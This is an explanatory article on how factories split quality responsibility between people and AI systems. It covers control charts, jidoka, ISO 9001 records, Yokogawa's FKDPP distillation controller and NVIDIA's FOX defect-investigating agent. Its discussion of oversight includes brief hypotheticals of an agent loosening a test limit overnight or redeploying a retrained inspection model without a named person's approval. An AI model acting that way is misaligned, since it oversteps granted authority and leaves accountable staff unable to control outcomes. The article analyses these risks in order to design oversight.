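# Autonomous factories and the division of responsibility for quality between operators and AI agents

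## How factories divide responsibility for quality, and what AI agents change

An autonomous factory is a plant where machines and software carry out production with few or no people on the shop floor. Machines took over much of the physical work decades ago, and the recent change is in the software. Manufacturers are connecting agentic production systems to their lines: programs, usually built on a language model, that observe a factory, plan several steps and call tools or machines to carry them out. An agent of this kind can investigate why products are failing inspection and propose a new machine setting, and some agents can make the change themselves. That work used to belong to engineers, quality staff and operators. (An operator is the person who runs or supervises a production line or process during a shift.)

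In a factory, quality means that a product meets its requirements, which may come from the customer, the law or the firm's own drawings. Someone has to detect problems, decide what to do about them and answer for the result. Factories have long divided these jobs among different people and given parts of them to machines, so an AI agent joins a division of labour that already has rules.

### Who does what on a circuit-board line

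In printed circuit board assembly, for example, a printer pushes solder paste through a stencil onto the bare board, a placement machine sets the components into the paste, and an oven melts the paste, which forms solid joints as the board cools. A camera system then compares the joints with reference images, and an electrical test follows.

Before production starts, a process engineer runs trials to set the process window, the range of settings within which the line makes acceptable boards. These settings include printing pressure, oven temperature and conveyor speed. The operator loads material, clears jams and keeps the line inside the window. Operators can often adjust a setting within the window, but the engineer decides whether to widen it.

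Inspection can pass a defective board, called an escape, or reject a good one, called a false reject. A stricter camera setting reduces escapes but increases false rejects, so many lines have a person recheck the boards the camera rejects. Quality staff then decide whether to release, rework or scrap the doubtful boards, a decision called disposition. A customer who receives a bad board complains to the firm rather than to any of these people.

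Suppose at two in the morning the camera starts to detect solder bridges, stray threads of solder that join two contacts. The operator stops the printer and cleans the stencil, and no more bridges appear. In the morning the engineer finds that the stencil is worn and orders a new one. Meanwhile, a quality engineer sets aside the 300 boards the line made before the stop and sends them for a further electrical test, because the camera can't detect bridges hidden under a chip. Some boards from the same run have already shipped, so the firm has to tell its customer.

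### Four meanings of "responsible"

Responsibility for quality that night can mean at least four things. The first is doing the task: the camera checked for bridges and the operator cleaned the stencil. The second is authority, the right to make a decision that takes effect. The operator had the authority to stop the printer but not to ship the 300 boards. The third is accountability inside the firm, which means having to explain an outcome to a superior and live with the consequences. A production manager can be accountable for the night's scrap without having touched a board. The fourth is liability, the legal duty to pay compensation or a penalty, which falls mostly on the company.

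A firm can easily give tasks to software, and can give it practical authority by connecting it to the controls and letting its choices take effect without a signature. But an AI agent can't be held accountable in the same way as a person, because it has no job to lose. The person who approved its connection to the line remains accountable, or nobody is if the firm forgot to name someone. An agent also can't be liable, because it is not a legal person. A manager may therefore be accountable for boards while no longer making, or even seeing, the decisions that determine whether they are good. Some industries give firms less freedom in how they divide these responsibilities. A drug maker, for example, must have a quality unit with the legal duty to approve procedures and to release or reject batches.

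### Control limits: a decision written down in advance

Factories were turning parts of quality work into fixed rules a century ago. Walter Shewhart developed the control chart at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, according to IEEE's *Control charts*, and it became the foundation of statistical process control. The chart shows a measurement over time, with a centre line at the average and a limit on either side. NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, part of the US standards institute's online handbook, gives three standard deviations above and below the average as the usual limits. A point outside the limits is a reason to look for a cause.

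Here is an invented example. A gauge measures the height of the solder paste on one board every two minutes. When the printer is running normally the average is 150 micrometres and the standard deviation is 5, so the control limits are:

150 − 3 × 5 = 135 micrometres and 150 + 3 × 5 = 165 micrometres.

If the heights are normally distributed, about one in 370 measurements from a healthy process will fall outside these limits. With 240 measurements in an eight-hour shift, the operator can expect roughly two false alarms every three shifts.

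Control limits are different from specification limits, which mark what the product needs. Suppose any height from 120 to 180 micrometres gives a sound joint. A board with a reading of 168 is then good, but if that reading is outside the control limits, something about the printer has probably changed. The operator gets a warning before the line makes scrap.

Setting the chart's limits is a choice about risk. Suppose the average drifts upward by 5 micrometres. With limits at three standard deviations, the chart needs 44 measurements on average to give a signal, which takes almost an hour and a half. Limits at two standard deviations cut the wait to about six measurements, but they produce some eleven false alarms a shift when the process is healthy, and operators who get that many will soon stop investigating them. NIST calls the customary figure "purely arbitrary" and says the decision depends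 on how much risk the management of the quality program will accept. The false-alarm rate also depends on whether the chart's assumptions hold. For a count of defects that averages 0.8, NIST calculates that the chance of a false alarm on the high side is 0.009, about nine times the nominal 0.001.

Once managers or engineers have chosen the limits, deciding whether to raise an alarm needs no judgement, but finding the cause still does. A point at 168 could come from a worn stencil, a new batch of paste or a warm room, and the chart cannot distinguish between them. A long run of points on one side of the centre line also calls for an explanation, even if every point is within the limits. Manufacturers now hope to use agents to search for these causes.

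### Jidoka: who may stop the line

At Toyota, both machines and workers can stop production, a practice the company calls *jidoka* and translates loosely as "automation with a human touch". A machine that detects an abnormality stops by itself, and a worker who notices one can pull a cord to stop the line. A display board called an *andon* lights up to call people to the spot. Toyota UK's *Jidoka* calls the machine's automatic stop "mechanical jidoka" and the operator's power to stop the flow "human jidoka".

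The idea comes from weaving. In 1896 Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota Group, developed a power loom with a device that stopped it when the crosswise thread broke. Toyota's *The Inventions and Ideas of Sakichi Toyoda* also describes a device that did the same for the lengthwise threads. Operators no longer had to watch each loom constantly, so one operator could run several at once. Flaws such as missing or tangled threads also became less common.

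Under jidoka, machines detect problems and have limited authority to stop, while people diagnose the problems, fix them and redesign the process. Toyota holds that people must do a job well by hand, and learn what its abnormalities look like, before they build detection into a machine. The company also maintains that only humans can carry out *kaizen*, the continual improvement of the work, however good machines, robots or IT become. This is a statement of company philosophy, not a test result. An agent that traces a defect to its source and proposes a better setting is doing at least part of the work Toyota reserves for people.

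Shigeo Shingo, an engineer who wrote about the Toyota system, counted twenty-three stages between purely manual and fully automated work. At the last stage, a machine would detect and correct its own problems. Shingo thought this too expensive to be worthwhile, and estimated that machines that detect problems but leave people to correct them give ninety percent of the benefit.

Risk, as well as cost, favoured leaving correction to people. Stopping the line is usually the cautious action because a false alarm loses only some minutes of output, although boards left in a hot oven can overheat and have to be scrapped. Any correction, however, can make quality worse. If an agent attributes a defect to the printing pressure when the stencil is at fault, its adjustment may add a second defect while the line runs at full speed.

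### What ISO 9001 requires

Many factories document how they divide quality work in the form set by ISO 9001, the most widely used standard for quality management. The standard applies to firms of any size in any trade and is voluntary, though customers often insist on it. The International Organization for Standardization launched the newest edition on September 16, 2026 (ISO, 2026). Certificates under the 2015 edition stay valid for three years after that date, according to Perry Johnson Registrars' *ISO 9001:2026* (2026), so auditors will be working with both editions for some time.

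ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026), the final draft of the new edition, requires top management to ensure that the firm assigns and communicates responsibilities and authorities for the relevant roles. Among other things, management must give someone the responsibility and authority for ensuring that processes deliver their intended results. The firm must also assign responsibilities and authorities for each process in its quality system, but top management itself takes accountability for the system's effectiveness. When a firm changes its quality system, it must consider whether to reallocate responsibilities and authorities, and how it will monitor the effect of the change. Giving an agent part of a quality engineer's work seems to be such a change.

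Three further clauses of ISO (2015) require a firm to record who made decisions about individual products and changes. The record of a product's release must include evidence that the product met the acceptance criteria and "traceability to the person(s) authorizing the release" (clause 8.6). When a firm reviews a change to production, it must record who authorised the change (clause 8.5.6). When a product fails its requirements, the record must identify "the authority deciding the action" (clause 8.7.2), a looser phrase that could include a committee or an office.

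These duties carry over into the new edition. Advisera's *ISO 9001:2015 vs. ISO 9001:2026*, a consultancy's clause-by-clause comparison, lists all three clauses under "No change". The table mistakenly lists a few other clauses as both changed and unchanged, but these three appear only once. Throughout the standard, the new edition replaces the 2015 instruction to "retain" records with references to information "available as evidence". Advisera takes this to mean that firms must still keep the evidence.

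For the circuit board, a record must link the released board to a named person. The clause does not require that person to have looked at the board. On a line that makes nearly a thousand boards a shift, the person more likely signed for the lot or approved the test program and its limits. This works as long as the limits don't change. If an agent loosens a test limit during the night, the person named in the record will not have approved the new limit.

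Changes to machine settings raise a similar difficulty. The wording leaves open whether an engineer who gave an agent general permission in March counts as the person who authorised its adjustment in June. A firm could plausibly settle this with the process window, by treating adjustments inside an approved window as ordinary running of the line and anything outside it as a change that a named person must authorise. This only works if the agent cannot change the window.

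### Factories with the lights off

Some plants already run for long stretches with nobody present. Manufacturers call this lights-out manufacturing because machines can work in the dark. FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, has run production this way since 2001. According to a 2003 press account, its robots built about 50 other robots in 24 hours and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days, and the company also turned off the heating and air conditioning. Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing's Changping district has eleven automated lines and can make 10 million phones a year, or about one every three seconds.

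Few factories work exclusively this way. Machine shops that leave equipment running overnight generally need people to remove finished parts and load new material. At a Philips plant in the Netherlands, 128 robots made electric razors, and the nine people who remained, all quality assurance workers, oversaw the end of the process.

Lights-out production relies largely on fixed programs. A programmable logic controller, the industrial computer that controls a machine, reads the machine's sensors and responds as an engineer has specified. For example, it cuts the heater if the oven is too hot and stops the machine if three boards in a row fail. The engineer can read the program beforehand to see what the machine will do in each case it covers. In any other case, the machine stops or keeps running, and a person has to come and deal with the problem.

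An agent is meant to handle the cases that the program leaves out. In the earlier example of solder bridges, it might pull up the camera images, notice that the bridges cluster in one corner of the board, check the cleaning log and the paste batch, and ask for a measurement of the stencil. It then forms a plan based on what it finds and chooses among actions such as cleaning the stencil, lowering the pressure or stopping the line, without following a sequence written by an engineer. One example is the factory manager agent, which investigates defects on an electronics line.

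Because of this flexibility, an engineer who approves an agent is approving a set of tools and permissions, rather than specific responses as with a fixed program. The engineer does not know which tools or permissions the agent will use on a given night, or why. Unlike a heater cut-off, an agent may also act for a reason that sounds sensible but is wrong.

### People in the loop and on the loop

Firms have two basic ways to keep a person involved. With a human in the loop, a person decides on each output of the system before it takes effect. Firms usually do this with an approval gate, a point where the system must wait for a person to accept or reject its proposed action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.

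An engineer in the loop sees the agent's proposal to lower the printing pressure and the reasons for it, and the pressure doesn't change until the engineer agrees. An engineer on the loop sees the change after the agent has made it and can reverse it, but the boards printed in the meantime were printed at the new pressure. At one board every thirty seconds, ten minutes of inattention means twenty such boards.

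Requiring approval also has drawbacks. At two in the morning there may be no engineer to ask, so the production line has to wait. An agent that asks every twelve minutes makes forty requests in an eight-hour shift, and a person who has approved thirty-nine of them may not read the fortieth carefully. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough.

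A firm can use both arrangements on one line. The agent might adjust the printer within the process window while an operator watches, but need approval for any change outside the window and for the disposition of every suspect board. Neither term defines how much authority the operator really has. An operator who sees the agent's conclusion but none of its evidence can reject it, but has little basis for deciding whether to. If the same operator must also explain each rejection to a production manager who wants the line moving, they will approve most of what the agent proposes.

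## A learning controller that runs a distillation column

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a controller called FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming) sets two valves on a distillation column, and nobody approves the individual settings. It learned the job by trial and error on a simulator. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, developed the method with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. FKDPP first ran the column for 35 days in early 2022, when the plant belonged to JSR. ENEOS Materials, which took over JSR's synthetic rubber business that April, formally adopted the controller in March 2023.

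FKDPP has no language model and can't investigate a defect or call a tool. It can only move valves. But it changes a real process by itself while people watch, so it shows what a human on the loop does in regular production.

### What the column does

A distillation column separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. Heat at the bottom turns part of the mixture into vapour, which rises through the column and meets liquid flowing down. The substance with the lower boiling point collects towards the top and the other towards the bottom. The column at Yokkaichi produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Butadiene is hard to separate from the substances mixed with it because their boiling points are similar.

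A distillation column produces a continuous stream, so individual units can't be rejected the way a camera rejects faulty circuit boards. Quality means keeping the stream's composition within specification, for example keeping the butadiene pure enough. If the composition drifts too far, everything the column makes is off-spec until someone corrects the conditions. Much of the quality work therefore consists of adjusting valves before there is any product to inspect.

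Changes in the column's liquid level can make the product worse, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an account of the project that includes interviews with plant staff. The level depends partly on how much heat the column gets. Some of this is waste heat the plant would otherwise lose, and the rest comes from steam, which costs money. The aim is to keep the level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

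### Why operators set the valves by hand

Process plants control many of their valves with a method called PID, short for proportional-integral-derivative. The controller compares a measurement with its target and calculates a valve setting from the difference, called the error:

valve setting = K₁ × present error + K₂ × accumulated error + K₃ × rate of change of the error

An engineer chooses the three constants. Suppose the target level is 50 percent, the actual level is 48 percent, and opening the valve raises the level. The first term opens the valve a little. If the level stays low, the second term opens it further. The third term reduces the opening as the level rises.

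This works well when one valve controls one measurement and conditions are steady. According to Yokogawa's *AI Control Learning Service*, it works badly when disturbances are large or when there is a long delay, called dead time, between moving a valve and seeing the effect. At Yokkaichi, rain or snow could suddenly change the air temperature and upset the column. There were also two valves to coordinate, and saving steam could conflict with holding the level.

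Advanced process control, or APC, uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond, and adjusts the targets of the PID loops accordingly. Yokogawa (2022) notes that APC works poorly with rapid vaporisation, large changes in the raw material and changes to the machinery. The plant's staff had tried and failed to automate the two valves with APC and with the ordinary control system, so operators watched the level, judged how far to open each valve and typed in the settings, around the clock.

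### State, action and reward

Reinforcement learning trains software through repeated trials. At each step the controller reads the state of the process, such as the level, temperatures and flows in the column, and takes an action, which here means setting each valve. The process responds, and the controller receives a reward, a number that is higher when the result is better. The loop then repeats from the new state. Over many trials the controller develops a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state, by shifting it towards the actions that bring more reward.

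Because a valve movement can take a while to have its effect, the controller tries to maximise a total over time, usually one that gives later rewards less weight:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps after r₁ counts about 35 percent as much as r₁.

Engineers write the formula for the reward, and in doing so they decide what counts as running the column well. Here is an invented formula:

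reward = −(level error)² − w × steam

The level error is in percentage points and the steam in tonnes per hour. Suppose the controller can either hold the level within 1 point of the target with 5 tonnes of steam, or let it drift 3 points away and use only 3 tonnes. If w is 1, the rewards are −6 and −12, so the controller learns to hold the level. If w is 5, they are −26 and −24, so it learns to save steam and let the level drift. An engineer can therefore shift the balance between quality and energy by changing w, without changing the column.

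Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute, makes the same point in Yokogawa (2023): "The key to reinforcement learning is how the reward function is designed." Matsubara recommends building the process industry's knowledge of control into that function.

A large plant also gives the controller a huge number of possible actions. Two valves with eleven positions each allow 121 combinations, but ten such valves allow about 26 billion. FKDPP treats each valve as a separate factor, hence the "factorial" in its name. With ten valves, it therefore evaluates 110 positions. It also limits how much the policy can change in one update. According to Matsubara, the method learns a robust policy in relatively few trials, even with many sensors and valves.

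### From the simulator to the plant

A controller that learns by trial and error makes mistakes, which could be dangerous with a flammable gas like butadiene, so Yokogawa trained it in simulation. The company had already tested FKDPP on a training rig with three water tanks in 2019 and on a simulation of an entire chemical plant in 2020. The project with JSR began in August 2020 and took a year and a half, including the 35-day run.

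Yokogawa built a model of the plant from its design information, and FKDPP trained on the model until it learned a usable policy. The companies then checked the policy against past operating data to see whether its control was stable and how it responded to problems. This check is limited because the data show only how the column responded to the operators' settings, not how it would have responded to different ones.

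In the next stage, FKDPP used live data to propose valve settings, and operators typed them into the distributed control system, the network of computers that runs the plant from its control room. The companies checked whether the process was stable, whether the product was within specification, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the settings.

During this stage, no setting took effect until an operator entered it. The companies used this human approval to test the controller. Once they were satisfied, they removed this step and connected FKDPP to the control system so that it could set the valves directly. They also planned what staff would do if the AI system malfunctioned.

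### Results

The continuous run lasted from January 17 to February 21, 2022, or 840 hours. The companies report that the product met its standards and that JSR shipped it. Operators had to monitor the column but rarely to intervene. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and by March 2023 it had run for almost a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C.

The companies say FKDPP eliminated off-spec product. They don't say how much off-spec product the column made under manual control, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

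The energy figure is more specific, at 40 percent less steam than under manual control. According to a footnote in the 2023 announcement, the comparison is with the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be only part of the steam the column uses. If a column used 10 tonnes of steam an hour, 4 of them to maintain the level, a 40 percent cut in those 4 would save 1.6 tonnes, or 16 percent of the total.

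Operators no longer had to enter settings for the two valves. The companies also report less mental stress and better safety, but give no measurements of either.

All these results come from the companies themselves. ENEOS Materials analysed plant data and passed the results to Yokogawa, which sells the controller, and Japan's industry ministry subsidised the original trial. The steam figures also come from different periods, so differences in weather or output could explain part of the saving. Perhaps the best evidence that FKDPP works is that ENEOS Materials kept using it, since a plant owner has little reason to keep a controller that spoils the product.

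The evidence that the controller can handle changes to the plant is less clear. The 2023 announcement states that the same control model could remain in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa's later account describes a new, more stable version that began operating in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both statements could be true if the old model still worked and the team replaced it anyway. In that case, most of the year's results came from the revised version.

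### What people still do

JSR chose the problems for the controller to solve and assessed its safety and validity. Yokogawa specified, built and maintained the system. Both companies' decisions therefore shape every valve movement, though Yokogawa, the supplier, had nobody on the shift.

The plant's control model keeps the level within 5 percent of its target in either direction. The staff would like to narrow this to about 2 percent, which they expect would further reduce the operators' workload.

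During a shift, operators watch the column and can take over. In the first 35 days they found this uncomfortable. A member of the production team recalled getting several calls from operators "asking if it was OK to stop the AI", because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. At Toyota, a worker who notices a problem is supposed to pull the cord without asking, but at least some of the operators at Yokkaichi wanted permission before stopping the controller. A firm that relies on operators to intervene should tell them, before the controller starts running, that they may do so on their own judgement and that nobody will blame them for a false alarm.

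The team says operators are now comfortable with FKDPP, and one member put its reliability at 100 percent. Some confidence is reasonable after a long period of good results, but it may also make operators slower to notice when the controller is wrong.

If something goes wrong, the team plans to stop the AI and return to normal operation, which for these two valves used to mean an experienced operator setting them by hand. Operators who no longer do this every day will get worse at it, and new ones may never learn. Masataka Masutani, who headed production technology at JSR and then at ENEOS Materials, gave the retirement of experienced staff as one reason for wanting the AI. Operators could maintain the skill by running the column by hand from time to time, though this would use more steam. Staff also say they pick up new know-how from watching how FKDPP adjusts the valves.

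Systems separate from FKDPP protect the plant against accidents. The plant kept its existing interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, and the control system works alongside emergency shut-off devices and fire protection. These protections are kept separate in large part because of functional safety standards, which govern the design of such systems.

### Responsibility without approval

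Requiring a person to approve each change would make little sense for this job. If FKDPP set the valves once a minute, someone would have had to approve 50,400 pairs of settings during the 35 days.

Factories have long let PID loops act without approval, but an engineer can predict the valve's movements from the formula. A learned policy is harder to predict. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among FKDPP's benefits, yet the controller's movements surprised people who had run the column for years. The engineer who approves such a controller relies mainly on tests of its behaviour.

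Suppose the engineers weight steam savings too heavily in the reward, and the level settles near the edge of its permitted band, where the butadiene is slightly impure. The operator on shift sees a level within limits and has no reason to step in. The mistake lies in the reward, in the width of the band, or in tests that failed to reveal the problem. It would be unfair to hold the operator accountable, but as the person in the room, the operator is the most likely to get the first phone call.

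A firm can prevent this by recording who approved the reward, the limits and the test results, and who must review them when the plant changes. A firm that follows ISO 9001 would naturally list these people as having authorised the controller's adjustments. The supplier's engineers may know more about the reward than anyone at the plant, but the plant's owner sells the butadiene and is still responsible to the customer.

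FKDPP's control of the valves does not give it authority over the separate decision to release or reject the finished butadiene. A plant can also give this kind of controller less authority over the process. Yokogawa describes arrangements in which AI sets targets for existing PID loops or only suggests targets to an operator.

### Wider use since 2022

Yokogawa began selling FKDPP in February 2023 as a service for edge controllers, small industrial computers that sit close to the equipment. Yokogawa (2023) also announced optional consulting and training. Model development now starts with two years of a plant's operating history, according to a diagram in PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025).

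A larger installation followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated FKDPP controllers run the unit that uses amine to remove acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa calls these controllers "agents", the usual term in reinforcement learning for programs that take actions, but they do not investigate defects or write plans as some other AI agents do. Yokogawa and Aramco introduced them in three phases until they controlled the core of the process. Yokogawa (2025) reports 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam use, about 5 percent less electricity use and far fewer manual interventions. These results are provisional because the detailed evaluation was still under way.

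On November 19, 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM control system that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard (Yokogawa (2026)). This should make it easier to connect a learned controller to a plant. But someone still has to choose a reward for each process and test the result as JSR's staff did. The team at Yokkaichi hopes to use FKDPP next in the polymerisation plant that turns butadiene into rubber, and expects this to be difficult.

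### An AI-assisted control room at Ruwais

FKDPP runs one part of a plant. Borouge, a plastics maker in Abu Dhabi, and Honeywell, an American maker of control systems, want AI to help run the control room. Honeywell IAC's *Honeywell and Borouge Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Petrochemical Operations in UAE* (2025) describes the proof of concept they announced in June 2025, which was meant to lead to the petrochemical industry's first AI-driven control room for full-scale, real-time operation.

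Borouge announced in January 2026 that it had completed the proof of concept in live production at its Ruwais complex. In the announcement, which Zawya carried, Borouge cites efficiency gains of up to 20 percent, 20 percent less downtime and operating costs up to 15 percent lower. It presents these figures as potential indicated by the trial, not as savings the plant has made.

Honeywell (2026) introduced the product behind the trial in June under the name Experion Cognition, with sales planned for the third quarter. The software makes recommendations and some automatic decisions to deal with abnormal situations before they set off an alarm. In several pilots, its predictions came an average of 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm, which could give an operator time to check a reading or call a colleague. Honeywell doesn't say how many of the predictions were false alarms.

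Site-wide use is still only a plan. As of June, Borouge planned to demonstrate the technology further and then assess whether to extend it to its other facilities. Production figures for 2026 will be a poor guide to whether it works, because Argus Media reports that debris from drone attacks had stopped some of Borouge's units and that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had reduced its sales.

The announcement also doesn't specify which decisions the software would make and which it would leave to the operator. Honeywell expects the software to widen operators' responsibilities and to let less experienced people run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. Such an operator would have to watch more equipment with less experience to judge it by. At Yokkaichi, by contrast, veterans who had set the valves by hand for years checked FKDPP's settings before it took control.

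## An agent that investigates defects on an electronics line

NVIDIA, the American chip maker, has published a design for software that can find out why a product failed. FKDPP can adjust a valve but can't do this. The design, called the Factory Operations Blueprint, or FOX, shows developers how to add a "factory manager agent" to a factory's existing systems. NVIDIA announced it in June 2026 at the Computex trade fair in Taipei, and in November published an example in which the agent deals with a faulty circuit board.

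FOX is a reference architecture, a design that developers adapt to each factory. Developers connect the factory's data and tools, configure the agents and define which decisions require operator review (NVIDIA, 2026). Two plants that use FOX could therefore divide responsibility for quality differently.

### The manager agent and its specialists

The manager agent runs on a large language model, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron. A language model only produces text, so a separate program, called a harness, connects it to the factory. FOX uses a harness called NemoClaw. In a typical agent of this kind, the model outputs a request, such as "get the oven temperatures from 01:00 to 02:00", and the harness runs the right tool and returns the result to the model as text. This repeats until the model has enough information to answer.

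The manager hands parts of the job to specialist agents. In the circuit-board example, a visual inspection agent examines images, a fleet management agent directs transport robots, and a root cause analysis agent searches the line's measurements. This division lets developers give each agent only the access it needs. The inspection agent, for example, needs access to images of the boards but not to the robots.

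Persistent memory keeps information from one task to the next. NVIDIA's related design for an agent that analyses machine alarms uses records of past repairs to check whether the same pattern has occurred before and whether the fix worked. This can save a lot of searching, but a wrong entry can mislead later investigations. Suppose a dirty stencil causes solder bridges, and they stop after an operator cleans the stencil and changes the solder paste at the same time. If the record lists the new paste as the fix, the agent may recommend changing the paste whenever a dirty stencil causes bridges again.

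A layer called OpenShell enforces the access rules. It runs the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can use only the files, networks and tools that developers list. NVIDIA describes these restrictions as runtime controls, meaning they apply while the agent is working. They don't depend on the model's judgement, so if the rules give the root cause agent no way to change the printing pressure, it can't do so. But access rules can't filter out bad diagnoses.

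A factory can run the whole system on its own premises, so that its production records and images stay inside its network. Morishige (2026), in *I thought about a Mini-FOX configuration to start small*, proposes a first trial with one production line and one camera.

### From the alert to the report

Like the night-shift example, NVIDIA's is set on a surface-mount circuit-board line. Suppose the fault is again a solder bridge.

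The process starts when automated optical inspection, the line's camera system, alerts the manager agent to a suspect board. The agent can safely begin work without asking anyone, because at this point it only reads data. But if the camera system passes a bad board, the agent gets no alert and nobody investigates.

Next, the visual inspection agent examines the board again. It calls Cosmos, a family of NVIDIA models, one of which can answer questions about an image in words. On many lines, a person does this second check. Like the camera, the agent can produce false rejects, which send good boards to rework, and escapes, which may reach a customer.

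Suppose the camera rejects 30 boards in a shift, 10 of them defective, and the agent judges 95 percent of each kind correctly. On average it will clear 19 good boards and half a bad one per shift, so one defective board will escape every two shifts unless a later test catches it. A developer could let the agent confirm defects alone but require an operator to look at every board it would clear. The operator would then check about 20 boards instead of 30, so the agent would save only a third of the work. To save the rest, the factory would have to let the agent clear boards without review and accept the escapes.

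Once the agent has confirmed the defect, the fleet management agent arranges for a robot to take the board to a rework station. This requires data on which robots are free and where they are. NVIDIA demonstrated this agent with ROS 2, open-source software for controlling robots, and Isaac Sim, its own robot simulator. A simulated delivery leaves out much that can go wrong on a factory floor, such as a blocked aisle or a dropped board.

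A mistaken delivery is easy to undo, since the robot can bring the board back. But sending a board to rework is also a disposition, a decision that quality staff normally make. A developer who lets the robot leave without approval may think of this only as transport and not notice that the agent is now making a quality decision. One solution is to have a technician review the board at the rework station before reheating it.

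The root cause analysis agent then searches for the cause of the defect. It uses Kumo Anomaly, a tool that looks for unusual patterns in time series, which are measurements in the order the machines recorded them. For a solder bridge, it might examine the printing pressure, paste height and oven temperature over the previous few hours. A control chart does a simpler version of this for one measurement. The agent can do this step alone too, because it only has to read data.

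However, an unusual measurement isn't necessarily the cause of a defect. Suppose the printing pressure changed at 01:40, the room became warmer at 01:45 and the first bridge appeared at 01:50. Either change could have caused the bridge, but so could something else. In the night-shift example, the cause was a worn stencil. If no sensor measures stencil wear, an agent can only infer it from other data, and it may wrongly blame something that a sensor does measure.

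In an early trial, Hitachi (2026) used a general-purpose language model that could search manuals and maintenance records to find the root causes of faults in equipment that fills products with refrigerant. The system could respond to a known fault, such as a gas leak. When a fault resembled a known one, it detected a clog but did not locate it, and when the fault was new, it got the cause wrong. This limits how useful such a system is, because experienced operators need the least help with faults they already know. Hitachi then designed a different agent around STAMP, a method of accident analysis. *CausalPulse* (Shyalika, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) combines anomaly detection with causal inference, two tasks that older systems usually handle separately.

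The agent's final output is a PDF report with the evidence and a recommended correction, such as replacing the stencil. The recommendation has no effect on the line until someone acts on it. A developer could connect the agent to the printer's controls, but would then have to decide which changes an engineer must approve.

The developer also has to decide what the line does during the investigation. If it keeps running, more boards may have the same fault. Diagnosing one board doesn't determine what to do with the hundreds that came before it.

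### Choosing when to ask a person

NVIDIA's alarm agent, which is separate from the circuit-board example, shows one way to set up an approval gate. For each alarm, the agent produces an observation, a likely cause, a remedy and a recommended action. If it finds that the result meets a confidence threshold and the action is within the factory's policy, it marks the action for automatic dispatch. Otherwise, a technician receives the case with the evidence attached.

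NVIDIA doesn't explain how the agent measures its confidence or how often its high-confidence answers are wrong. Suppose an agent handles 100 alarms an hour and marks 80 of them for automatic dispatch. If 2 percent of those 80 are wrong, the agent will start about 13 mistaken actions in an eight-hour shift without a technician reviewing them. The technician sees only the other 20 alarms an hour, where the agent's confidence was lower, so can't judge from experience how well it handles the rest. A factory could estimate the error rate by having someone check a random sample of the automatic cases.

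NVIDIA acknowledges that the agent will occasionally choose the wrong tool or give the right tool bad inputs. Such mistakes can be hard to spot. If an agent requests the temperatures of oven 3 for a board that went through oven 2, it will get a normal-looking curve and may rule out the oven. An agent can be highly confident and still make this mistake, so a factory might prefer to base approval on how much harm an action could do rather than on the agent's confidence.

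According to NVIDIA's June announcement, factory manager agents in FOX can find where an inspection model is inaccurate, collect or generate new training images, retrain the model and put the new version into production, all automatically. But a new version may pass boards that the old one rejected, just as a looser test limit would. A factory that follows ISO 9001 would do well to treat the new version as a change that a named person must authorise. That person could first test it on boards whose defects the quality staff already know.

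### From gathering evidence to judging a case

NVIDIA's account of alarm handling describes the work the agent takes over. A technician looks up whether the machine has had the same alarm before and what fixed it, finds the procedure for that error code, and works out whether the signal is real. They then write a recommendation for others to act on. With an agent, the technician starts from a finished recommendation and has to judge whether it is right.

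Operators can check some of an agent's findings more easily than others. At Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, an agent watches people assemble products and alerts them to mistakes such as a forgotten screw. Operators can replay a video of the mistake and ask the agent about it. NVIDIA reports a 67 percent fall in defect rates and 7 percent lower labour costs per assembly line. An operator can confirm a missing screw by looking at the video or the product, but a claim that the oven caused a solder bridge is harder to check because a picture of the bridge is consistent with several causes.

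Operators who gather the evidence themselves know what they looked at and what they couldn't find, while those who work from an agent's report know only what it contains. The agent may have ruled out the solder paste after one reading or never considered it, and the operator can't tell which from a confidently written paragraph about the oven. The report will also leave out smeared paste or a scraping noise at the printer if no sensor detected it.

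A useful report would therefore include the original images and the machine and time range for every chart. It would list the other causes the agent considered, the evidence against each, and any data it tried but failed to get. If the agent relied on the record of a past repair, the operator should be able to open it. The report should also propose a check that could prove the diagnosis wrong. If the diagnosis is a worn stencil, for example, someone can measure the stencil before ordering a new one.

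NVIDIA's software can also keep a trace, a log of the agent's steps that staff can replay. This would help an engineer reconstruct the investigation the next day. An operator whose line has stopped at two in the morning is unlikely to read it, so the report still needs to include the facts on which the diagnosis depends.

Managers may not allow time for operators to check the agent's work. If an investigation used to take an hour and the agent's report takes five minutes to read, a manager might plan for five minutes, even though checking the main evidence would take twenty. The pressure to save time can be considerable, since a Siemens report cited by NVIDIA estimates that unplanned downtime costs an average large plant in the sectors it surveyed $253 million a year. If the operator signs after five minutes and the diagnosis is wrong, the record will still show that the operator approved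 the correction, although the agent selected the evidence.

### Erlangen and the first users

Siemens, the German industrial group, tests AI at its electronics factory in Erlangen, which makes drives and frequency converters. In October 2026 Siemens announced two new applications that it had developed there with NVIDIA in less than ten months and that the companies had tested in live production. One plans production and the other prepares inspection. Unlike the agents in the circuit-board example, neither investigates defects.

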